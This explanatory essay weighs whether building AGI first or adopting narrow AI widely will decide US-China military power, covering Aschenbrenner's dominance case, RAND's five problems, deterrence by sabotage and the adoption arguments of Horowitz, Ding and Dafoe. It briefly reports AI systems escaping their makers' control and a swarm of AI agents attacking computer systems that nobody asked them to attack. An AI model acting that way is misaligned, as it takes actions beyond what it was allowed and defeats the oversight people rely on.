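# Will AGI, or the adoption of narrow AI, decide the balance of military power?

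## What the dispute is about and how it arose

Military planners and scholars disagree about how artificial intelligence (AI) will shift the balance of power between states, above all between the United States and China. Some expect the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, to gain a military lead that no rival can counter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this view in a 2024 essay. Others, among them the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Jeffrey Ding, expect the outcome to depend on how widely and how well armed forces adopt AI, which takes training, data, procurement and doctrine. Much of the AI they have in mind is narrow, built for a limited task such as recognising a vehicle in a video feed.

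A government that expects AGI to decide the balance of military power has reason to spend heavily on a few laboratories, guard them closely and accept some danger to build AGI first. If it thinks the adoption of narrow AI will be decisive instead, it will spend on drones, data systems and trained people, and it can tolerate a rival reaching a laboratory milestone a few months earlier.

### The terms

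There is no settled definition of AGI, and the choice of definition can affect the conclusions people reach. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, defined AGI as AI that would equal or beat people in every cognitive domain and, in the wording reported by the trade news site MeriTalk, "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". That is close to what most writers call superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd, uses a less demanding definition, human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks, and allows that the threshold may be unknowable. Both are researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the US military.

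The USCC's definition almost guarantees that a lead in AGI looks decisive, because its holder would out-think everyone else at weapons design, hacking and strategy. Under the looser definition, several companies in two countries might reach AGI within months of each other, and no one could be sure of the date. The two camps disagree partly because they have different definitions in mind.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the kind of lead at issue a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he defined it as a level of technological and other advantages that would enable the project that builds the AI to "achieve complete world domination". This requires far more than winning battles more cheaply. China and Russia both hold nuclear weapons, and a state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with such weapons after absorbing a surprise attack. To gain a decisive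 strategic advantage over such a state, a rival would have to destroy that capability, block it or make the state afraid to use it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Diffusion is the spread of a technology after its invention across users, industries and countries, including rivals, whereas adoption happens inside one organisation.

In a US military document, "super intelligence" may now mean narrow AI, such as a vehicle-recognition program. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a fuller definition for Congress. In November the Pentagon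 renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Existing programmes continue as before, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Terrill (2026) noted in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

The line between narrow and general AI is blurring too. A drone's target recogniser is clearly narrow, but armed forces now also use the kind of general language models that civilians use. The Pentagon offers its staff such models through a portal called GenAI.mil. By July 2026 a task force was fitting them into the daily work of the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, as Collins (2026) described in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. Maven,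 the Pentagon's main targeting software, has reportedly run a general language model too. The two camps' variables are therefore more closely linked, because a laboratory advance can reach a unit as a software update if the unit already works with a general model, but may otherwise go unused.

As of late 2026, the best general models, working as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved mathematical conjectures that had gone unproved for decades. These models meet some loose definitions of AGI but fall short of the USCC's. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts expect superintelligence as early as 2027 because AI is already speeding up AI research.

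### From an arms race to an AGI race

When talk of an "AI arms race" spread in 2017, few people who used the phrase meant AGI. In September of that year, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The military uses then under discussion were mostly narrow, such as sorting drone video or steering swarms. China also published a national AI plan that year, with goals for factories, hospitals, transport and public administration as well as for the military. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that the rhetoric of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

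AGI became the object of the race after ChatGPT, released in late 2022, showed the public that one model could handle a wide range of tasks. OpenAI, its maker, set out its plans for AGI in early 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" brought the idea to national-security readers in 2024, and that November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made a race to AGI its top recommendation to Congress.

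The arms race of 2017 consisted of several separate contests. A state could trail in swarms while leading in surveillance, and if it fell behind one year it could still catch up the next. An AGI race, by contrast, has a single threshold, and crossing it first would supposedly bring an advantage large enough to outweigh every other lead.

### Is it a race at all?

Some critics reject the idea of an AI race altogether. They argue that a race needs a finish line the runners agree on, a prize for whoever comes first, and rivals who are actually running. ÓhÉigeartaigh made this argument in 2025, and *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), has since made it at length.

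Arbel and Tokson contrast military AI with the space race, which had a finish line in the Moon landing. Military AI capabilities simply accumulate, with no such endpoint. A leading country could make its victory permanent only by disabling the loser for good, through conquest, destruction of its research base or a credible threat of annihilation. Arbel and Tokson want politicians who speak of "winning" to admit that the word would have to mean this.

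They argue that the prize is small because AI knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. The company kept its methods quiet, but the release proved that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1. Rivals also train their models on a leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic has documented campaigns in which three Chinese firms used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. So a leader who speeds up may also speed up its competitors.

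Arbel and Tokson consider two possible exceptions. The first is technology such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where leads have lasted for decades, but those leads rest on factories and manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a paper. The second is AI that improves itself, which might turn a small lead into a huge one. They doubt it will, because research usually meets diminishing returns and because hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck. This is the weakest part of their argument, since the o1 episode shows how fast a competent follower caught up when people did the research, and is much weaker evidence about a period in which the leader's models do most of it.

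Whether China is racing the United States to AGI depends on whether "China" means its government or its companies. In *Two Loops*, a paper written for the USCC, Luong (2026) describes a Chinese strategy built on openly released models and rapid deployment across the economy. The Chinese term usually translated as AGI refers to broadly capable AI, with uses such as manufacturing productivity in mind, and does not equate it with human intelligence. Luong leaves open whether Beijing prefers this strategy or has fallen back on it because American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips. But Chorev and Predd (2025) write in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that leading companies in both countries are racing to achieve AGI.

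The usual reply to the critics is that states act on what they fear a rival may gain, whether or not the fear is sound. The political scientist Karl Mueller makes this point in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Even if no AI could ever make a disarming first strike possible, a government that believed its rival was about to gain that ability might still attack first. Miles Brundage, another contributor, expects such a belief to create overwhelming pressure to do so. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in the period before AGI, when each side is guessing at the other's progress. She concludes that a faster and more transparent race might be safer, whereas Brundage thinks speed itself is the hazard.

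Arbel and Tokson accept most of this but draw the opposite conclusion. If fear drives the race, then officials who keep announcing a race add to the fear. Each side sees the other's investment as aggression and invests in response. Arbel and Tokson disagree with their opponents about whether restraint by one side would calm the other. If Chinese leaders discount American statements and watch American data centres instead, dropping the word "race" will change little. The critics have shown that the metaphor is loose, but not that the rivalry would fade without it.

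### What US official bodies have backed

American institutions have endorsed both answers, sometimes in the same document.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) backed AGI most firmly. In the first of 32 recommendations published on November 19, 2024, it asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commissioners stressed partnerships with private companies but offered no specific investment strategy.

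Two years on, the commission's attention has moved. Luong's March 2026 paper describes China's approach as a theory that leadership comes from "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than from a single breakthrough model. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control the whole chain of AI technology, from chips to models. Its AI proposals, as summarised in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), cover security reviews for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive American uses and tighter conditions on chip exports. The summary mentions no AGI programme. The idea may have lapsed without anyone rejecting it. Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, who discussed the proposal with Axios (2025) soon after its release, are now the commission's chair and vice chair.

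The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", describes a race that is largely about diffusion. It opens by arguing that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", and that economic and military benefits will follow. A large ecosystem means many users, many applications and foreign customers for American chips and models. The government's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, calls this a race for "Super Intelligence" but repeats the argument about the largest ecosystem almost word for word.

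The Pentagon uses the language of a race, and it measures success in military AI by how quickly working systems reach the forces. Alongside its AI strategy of January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that in military AI "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between an AI's behaviour and what people want from it. The strategy is still in force, at least in spirit. Cameron Stanley, who runs the renamed Super Intelligence Office, said in November that his department had "moved beyond experimental prototypes".

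In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon (U.S. Congress, 2025). When the provision became law that December, the body had been renamed the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", but AGI stayed in its remit. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025) puts the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer jointly in charge. The committee must draft a policy for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, track any pursuit of AGI by adversaries and develop defences against its use. It must also assess how general-purpose AI would affect doctrine, training and the authority of commanders, which is an adoption question. The statute does not define AGI.

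The Pentagon had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. The committee's report is due by January 31, 2027, with an unclassified part for the public, and its mandate expires at the end of 2027.

### RAND's five problems

A third position declines to bet on either answer. Its main statement is a paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, which Mitre presented to a Senate subcommittee as *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He opened with a scenario. A leading AI company announces that its next model can do the work of one million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. What would the US government do? Mitre and Predd consider AGI plausible enough to prepare for, and its timing and consequences too uncertain to build a whole strategy on. They sort the trouble it could bring into five problems:

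1. Wonder weapons: AGI might give its first owner a sudden and decisive military capability, for instance a cyberattack that cripples an enemy's ability to retaliate.
2. Systemic shifts in power: AGI might change the foundations of national strength, such as economic productivity, science and military competitiveness, in favour of whoever makes best use of it.
3. Non-experts with weapons of mass destruction: AGI might guide people without training through the making of, say, a pathogen.
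4. Artificial entities with agency: AI systems might act on their own in ways that their makers cannot control.
5. Instability: the pursuit of AGI might itself cause an arms race or a war, whatever the technology turns out to do.

The first problem is the AGI camp's thesis, and the second is close to the adoption camp's. Mitre and Predd list both and treat neither as settled. In a talk with the same title, summarised by the research firm NSI (2025), Mitre warned that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, a crash programme to get the wonder weapon first would add to the instability and leave less time to learn how to control the system.

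Chorev and Predd want leaders to have plans ready to adapt, whether they are bullish or bearish about AI. RAND practises this approach in "Day After AGI" exercises, where participants play the president's senior security advisers responding to a sudden advance. Such preparation is cheap and useful under either theory, but it helps less with the expensive choices. Governments have to divide their defence budgets between giant computing clusters and the slower work of equipping and retraining units, and that division depends on how likely one thinks the first problem is compared with the second.

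## The case that the first state with AGI wins

In his 2024 essay Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AGI would first take over the work of AI researchers. The automated researchers would then build superintelligence, giving its owner billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human. They would make decades of military progress in a few years. Robots would then automate the factories, so the leading state could build new weapons in enormous numbers. Aschenbrenner concludes that any military without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed".

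The first step matters most because it explains why a small lead would grow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the whole view the "dominance doctrine" and sets out its reasoning. Human researchers have so far set the pace of progress in AI. Once AI does the research, a better model produces its successor sooner, so whoever starts slightly ahead pulls further ahead with each generation. According to this reasoning, a follower never catches up even if chips run short, because the leader's AI can help to design faster ones and speed up their manufacture.

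Aschenbrenner grants that the United States could fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere. He thinks superintelligence is different because it would improve every kind of weapon at once. He estimates that a century of military innovation could happen in less than a decade, while the leading country's economy grew by tens of per cent a year. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but he expects the lead to be decisive even if superintelligence is far from "godlike".

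The argument also assumes that the winner can control the AI it has built. According to Amadori and colleagues, this assumption separates believers in dominance from those who expect superintelligence to escape human control altogether. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could come to rule a world that now has no ruler, but add that the AI might do so instead if it escaped that state's control.

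### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times the defender's numbers against entrenched troops, but the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers. It won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead and 31 tanks lost, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

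The comparison is strongest for the longest leads in that range. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the usual speed, so a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's 20 or 30, while a one-year lead would equal ten years and a six-month lead only five. His further claim that "mere months" might be enough therefore needs a different mechanism. He suggests that the owner of the first superintelligence could win before building new weapons in bulk, by hacking an enemy's forces to shut them down, threatening every opposing leader with small drone swarms, or using new bioweapons.

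The political scientist Stephen Biddle disputed the technological explanation for the coalition's victory in a 1996 article, "Victory Misunderstood". Iraqi troops prepared their positions badly, often failed to post sentries, and shot poorly. US Marines in older tanks and light armoured vehicles suffered very few losses, which is hard to explain if the newest equipment won the war. Biddle concluded that advanced weapons and Iraqi mistakes multiplied each other's effect, and that the coalition would have suffered far heavier losses with the same weapons against a skilled defender.

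If Biddle is right, a 20-year lead guarantees a rout only against an army that makes such mistakes, and nobody knows whether China's would, because it has not fought a major war since 1979. His evidence applies less to a wider gap. An army of 1914 could not have avoided defeat by the coalition of 1991, however well it dug its trenches. The comparison also leaves out the time it takes to field new weapons. The coalition's weapons were already in service in 1991, with crews who had trained on them for years, whereas a lead in superintelligence would begin as a lead in designs.

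### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of this reasoning, although he now wants AI development to slow down. In earlier essays quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he hoped that democracies could turn a temporary lead in AI into a "durable advantage", perhaps even an "eternal 1991" in which they kept the upper hand. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argued that tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models might secure the lead the company wanted, 12 to 24 months.

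Anthropic's version is more guarded than Aschenbrenner's. The company expects a continuing contest with no finish line, in which the quality of models matters most but is "not sufficient". It says China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. But it is as confident as Aschenbrenner about military use, and says that a state could field a new capability in targeting or swarm coordination in "weeks, not years". The political scientist Jeffrey Ding replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the company's source for this claim discussed weapons development in the Ukraine war, where he thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in drones.

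By September 2026, two developments had convinced Amodei that AI was advancing too fast. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He also described an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then an agreement among democracies to limit the pace of progress, then talks with authoritarian governments.

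Under Amodei's plan, democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China. Amodei argued that if Chinese projects pulled ahead, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He said he agreed with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had said days earlier that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026). Amodei also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China. China's commerce ministry responded angrily to the plan (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

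In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a better model leads to military domination "more asserted than demonstrated". Drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and units trained to use them. He argues that a lead would matter if one side could carry out cyberattacks that the other could neither detect nor recover from, and if that gap outlasted the next model release. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, in which Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that a Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state.

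Bauschard's second objection is less damaging than it looks, because Amodei names loss of control as the first danger of a Chinese lead, and military domination as the danger that follows if China avoids losing control. The demand for a mechanism is harder to answer, and mentioning drones is not enough.

Amodei's own proposals would also weaken the mechanism Aschenbrenner relies on. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the runaway AI research that is supposed to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. A country that adopted such limits would use some of its lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner also recommends, and would have less left for military use.

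### What a rival would do

A government that accepts Aschenbrenner's premise and finds itself behind has a strong reason to sabotage the leader's project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds on that inference to propose a doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. Under the doctrine, each great power would refrain from seeking sole control of superintelligence because it expected the others to sabotage the attempt. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the likely means as cyberattacks on data centres, or even physical strikes on computing sites and their power supply.

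On this view, rivals become less likely to let anyone achieve dominance as the prospect of it becomes more convincing. But they can sabotage a project only if they see the danger in time, and a decisive advance might consist of a few months of software work inside a guarded building. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre could also start the war that the doctrine is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja accept in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the threat of sabotage needs stabilising measures around it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that the US government rehearse when it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

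The worse a state expects second place to be, the more appealing racing and sabotage become. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. A state scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Each state therefore does better by racing whatever its rival does, but when both race, each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs because racing makes war and loss of control more likely, for the winner as well. They add that if the winner doesn't gain a decisive strategic advantage, losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror", because the winner could not dominate the other nations and they might catch up.

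Schmidt changed his emphasis later in 2025, when he and Selina Xu wrote in the *New York Times* that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI risked leaving the United States behind China, which was "much more focused on using the technology we have now". Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* compared this with an article from a few months earlier in which Schmidt had expected AI at the level of top scientists by the end of the decade. His point about neglected uses of existing AI still holds, but his other reason, that science had found no clear path to AI that surpasses humans, is much less convincing now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

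### How long a lead would last

In 2018 Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, gave the standard argument against one AI developer pulling far ahead of the rest. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already be transforming the economy. Progress would be fast but continuous, with competitors close behind at every stage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, replied in 2019 that continuous progress could still produce a decisive advantage, because a lead of a given number of months matters more when everything moves faster. He later cited the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred men with somewhat better technology overthrew empires. Smallpox and local allies contributed heavily to those victories, so the conquests don't isolate the effect of technology.

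Christiano and Kokotajlo can both be right, because a lead can be large but short. Suppose that progress runs at ten times today's speed and the follower is six months behind. The leader is then ahead by the equivalent of five years of progress at today's speed. But the follower reaches the same level six months later, unless the leader's research keeps accelerating away from it. The leader has to design a weapon, build it in quantity, trust it and use it within those six months. That might be long enough for an attack made purely of software, but a fleet of interceptors would need factories first.

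Estimates of the American lead over China depend on what is measured. The lead in computing power is very large. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the overall American advantage at tenfold and equates that with one to two years of progress. Yet in May 2026 Anthropic described the best American models as "at least several months ahead", and called even that estimate uncertain.

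Anthropic blames the difference on gaps in the export controls and on the distillation of American models. It has a commercial interest in this account, since tighter controls would also hold back its competitors. But Aschenbrenner had already warned of the same weakness. He thought an American lead would be worth little unless the laboratories improved their security, because the key ideas could pass to China in a one-hour call and a spy could steal a finished model. Anthropic wants policy to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but the lead it reported in May was closer to the "mere months" that Aschenbrenner said would be decisive only in a very rapid intelligence explosion.

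The acceleration that Amodei reported in September could widen the gap. Automated researchers run on chips, so a country with ten times the computing power could run far more of them. If a company kept its best model to itself, rivals would also have no outputs to copy. This is the best current reason to expect a longer lead, but it holds only if computing power continues to matter more than leaked ideas. The small gap between models in May is evidence against that condition.

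### Whether a lead could defeat nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used. Better sensors would find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip across the border and sabotage the weapons. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. Elsewhere he imagines hacking that cripples an adversary's forces, or a new discovery that disables the warheads from a distance.

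Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined the main routes in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025: finding and destroying the weapons, cutting the links through which leaders command them, and shooting down the missiles. They found serious obstacles to each, even for very capable AI, and doubted that a leader could be sure enough of success to try. One obstacle is that seawater blocks light and most radio waves beyond short distances, so submarine hunters depend largely on sound. Better software can detect fainter signals, but only where a sensor is in place to record them. The side being targeted can also respond with decoys, tunnels and jamming. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome such countermeasures.

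Cyberattack looks more promising because it needs no factories. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees that this is where AGI would be most likely to outperform people. But militaries keep their most critical systems off outside networks, and he sees no reliable way for an AI to reach them. Attackers have occasionally reached isolated systems by getting someone to carry in an infected device, but a disarming strike would have to do this at every important site at once.

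Suppose a state has ten hidden launchers and an attacker can destroy each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the probability for each launcher rises to 0.99, the chance of destroying all ten rises to about 90%, which still leaves one chance in ten that at least one survives to fire. With 100 launchers, the chance of destroying them all at 0.99 each falls to about 37%. A state that fears such an attack can therefore protect itself by building more launchers, and China has been enlarging its arsenal quickly.

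Missile defence helps the attacker. If a strike destroys each launcher with probability 0.9, and interceptors stop nine in ten of the remaining missiles, each launcher has only a 1% chance of landing a missile. That is as good as a strike that destroys each launcher with probability 0.99 and has no missile defence behind it. This is the most persuasive part of Aschenbrenner's nuclear argument, because factories run by robots could in principle produce interceptors in bulk. But each additional layer of defence takes time to build, and a rival would see much of the build-up before it was finished.

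All these figures hold only if each launcher's survival is independent of the others', and a single breakthrough in sensing would link their fates. Suppose a new sensor has a 90% chance of defeating the enemy's concealment, in which case the attacker finds and destroys all ten launchers. Otherwise, all ten survive. Each launcher still has a 90% chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying all ten has risen from 35% to 90%. The attacker also runs a 10% risk of facing the entire arsenal. One overlooked countermeasure could make the sensor fail, and the attacker could not test it against the real target without revealing it.

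Whether a government would accept such odds depends on what it fears. Weisiger argues that rational leaders would almost never attempt a disarming strike as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and a single one can do intolerable harm. Aschenbrenner expects hiding to lose that advantage, so Weisiger's argument cannot settle their disagreement about sensors. But it does show that a disarming strike would require sensors that can find every submarine, because a single one left could destroy a dozen cities.

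### From superior force to dominance

Even a reliable disarming strike would not give a state everything that "complete world domination" implies. Weisiger points out that the United States had enough firepower in Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose the governments it wanted, and that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Weisiger also expects people to resist an occupier more stubbornly if they suspect that propaganda is written by AI.

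A state with a decisive lead might want something narrower than governing the world. Amadori and colleagues describe how it could use or threaten force to shut down every other AI programme and so make its lead permanent. It would have to find and disable data centres and chip factories, which are large, fixed in place and use a lot of electricity, but it would not need the consent of the people living around them. In Aschenbrenner's milder version, the United States, once clearly ahead, offers China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference if China accepts limits on AI. The political limits Weisiger describes would be less of an obstacle to either plan than to governing the world. But if China could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, it could refuse the offer, and it could respond to an attack on its data centres by threatening American cities.

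## The case that adoption decides

Aschenbrenner's argument may fail well before it reaches nuclear weapons, when an armed force has to put a laboratory's finished model to use. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw emerging capabilities at the Pentagon under President Biden, has made this objection since before AGI became the goal of the race. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he called AI an enabler, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile or a tank. An engine adds to military power only after someone builds trucks with it and reorganises supply around them.

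Horowitz's main example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was also the world's best operator of battleships, and it saw the carrier's aircraft as spotters for them. The Japanese and American navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare. Horowitz warned that the United States could repeat this experience with AI by inventing the technology and then losing to a country that used it better.

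### Three assumptions about AGI

In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, the host asked Horowitz whether China might attack the United States to stop it from reaching AGI. Horowitz replied that this fear rests on three assumptions:

1. AGI is a finish line, and whoever crosses it gains a sudden jump in capability.
2. Second place is worth nothing, because the jump cancels out whatever everyone else has.
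3. Progress is visible enough for an attacker to know what to hit and when.

He doubts all three. He argues that a leader even slightly unsure of them might prefer to wait and try to catch up rather than start a war with a nuclear power.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on something like the first two assumptions but not the third. Secrecy even protects whoever is ahead, because rivals cannot sabotage progress they cannot detect. Doubts about visibility therefore weaken the case for a preventive attack but not the case for a decisive lead.

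Horowitz has a better objection to the lead itself. He argues that its believers equate a technical breakthrough with government adoption. He worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while budgeting rules and old bureaucracies hold back the government, and that China will get there later but put the results to use faster. He grants that if AGI amounted to 10,000 tireless Einsteins, it would produce many breakthroughs, perhaps in stealth, batteries or undersea sensing, though nobody can say beforehand which would come or when. That is a large concession, because a disarming nuclear strike would require better undersea sensing.

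*The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Horowitz and Kahn, *Foreign Affairs*, 2025) made two claims, and the first has held up much worse than the second. The first was that superintelligence was probably not imminent. The article said that the best language models still had many of the weaknesses of 2022, including shallow reasoning, brittle generalisation and a lack of long-term memory. "Shallow reasoning" no longer describes models that can prove long-open conjectures. City Journal reported that by the last days of 2025 some technology commentators were already announcing that AGI had arrived, because of a coding agent. They were using a loose definition, but Horowitz and Kahn's description of the AGI race as "racing toward a myth" now looks like a poor basis for policy.

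Their other claim, about adoption, doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive. Nikolaus Otto invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but cars took decades to become common, and Ford dominated the early market because of how it built cars, not because of its engines. In the same way, a country could produce the best models and still fall behind one that made better use of slightly worse ones. Horowitz and Kahn cite estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver results. The figure comes from an earlier generation of models and will become outdated, but the argument holds as long as people have to do most of the work of putting AI to use.

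### What electricity did for armies and navies

In *Engines of power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who works at the AI company DeepMind, turned the comparison with electricity into a theory and tested it. They start from what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and needs changes in other technologies before it delivers its full benefits. They argue that when such a technology reaches the armed forces, it sets off a "general-purpose military transformation". Its effects spread across many functions rather than depending on a single weapon. They come late, because armies first have to retrain people and reorganise. Some are indirect, because the technology also makes civilian industry more productive, which lets a country make more and better arms.

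If that is right, armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry should gain the most. Ding and Dafoe looked for this pattern in military electrification from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War.

Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and electrical firing of guns, rather than the death rays that writers at the time expected. The dreadnought, the battleship that made its predecessors obsolete, could shoot accurately at long range partly because electrical communications and rangefinders let the crew direct all its guns from one position. All of this took time. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

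To test who gained, Ding and Dafoe compared Britain, which had a strong electrical industry, with Russia, which did not. Russia was also poorer, so it might have lagged in any new technology. To check this, they added a second comparison using submarines, which arrived in the same period and also disrupted naval warfare but had very few civilian uses. If general backwardness explained Russia's trouble with electricity, Russia should have done just as badly with submarines.

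Russia did much better with submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Baltic, its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines sank 15 there in total. In electrical communications, by contrast, the two countries were at opposite extremes. The Russian military trained scientists, subsidised industry, built good electric mines and pioneered radio jamming in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own, and when the war cut off imports, its factories could not make the missing transformers and instruments. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans had access to Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners.

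The submarine comparison supports the theory, though Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case. A submarine fleet needs far fewer trained people than an army-wide communications network, so the size of the task may explain part of the gap.

Ding and Dafoe suggest that AI's gestation, counted from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, could last until around the 2050s if it follows electricity's timetable. That estimate covers the whole transformation, and single applications can arrive much sooner. An application that took 15 years from 2012, as radio took in the navy, would arrive in 2027. They also note that some AI systems can act autonomously, which electricity never could.

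### Who gains when AI spreads

Horowitz and Ding agree that use matters more than invention, but they disagree about who benefits. In 2018 Horowitz expected that if commercial companies kept driving AI, and military algorithms stayed close to civilian ones, the technology would spread quickly to armed forces around the world. That could narrow the gap between the United States and China, and between other countries. Ding and Dafoe compare AI to electricity, arguing that an army does not electrify just by acquiring a dynamo. Many states can obtain the technology, but few have the engineers and industry to work it into everything they do, so AI may entrench countries that are already strong. Ding and Dafoe think a broad base of competent AI engineers matters more than a few star researchers.

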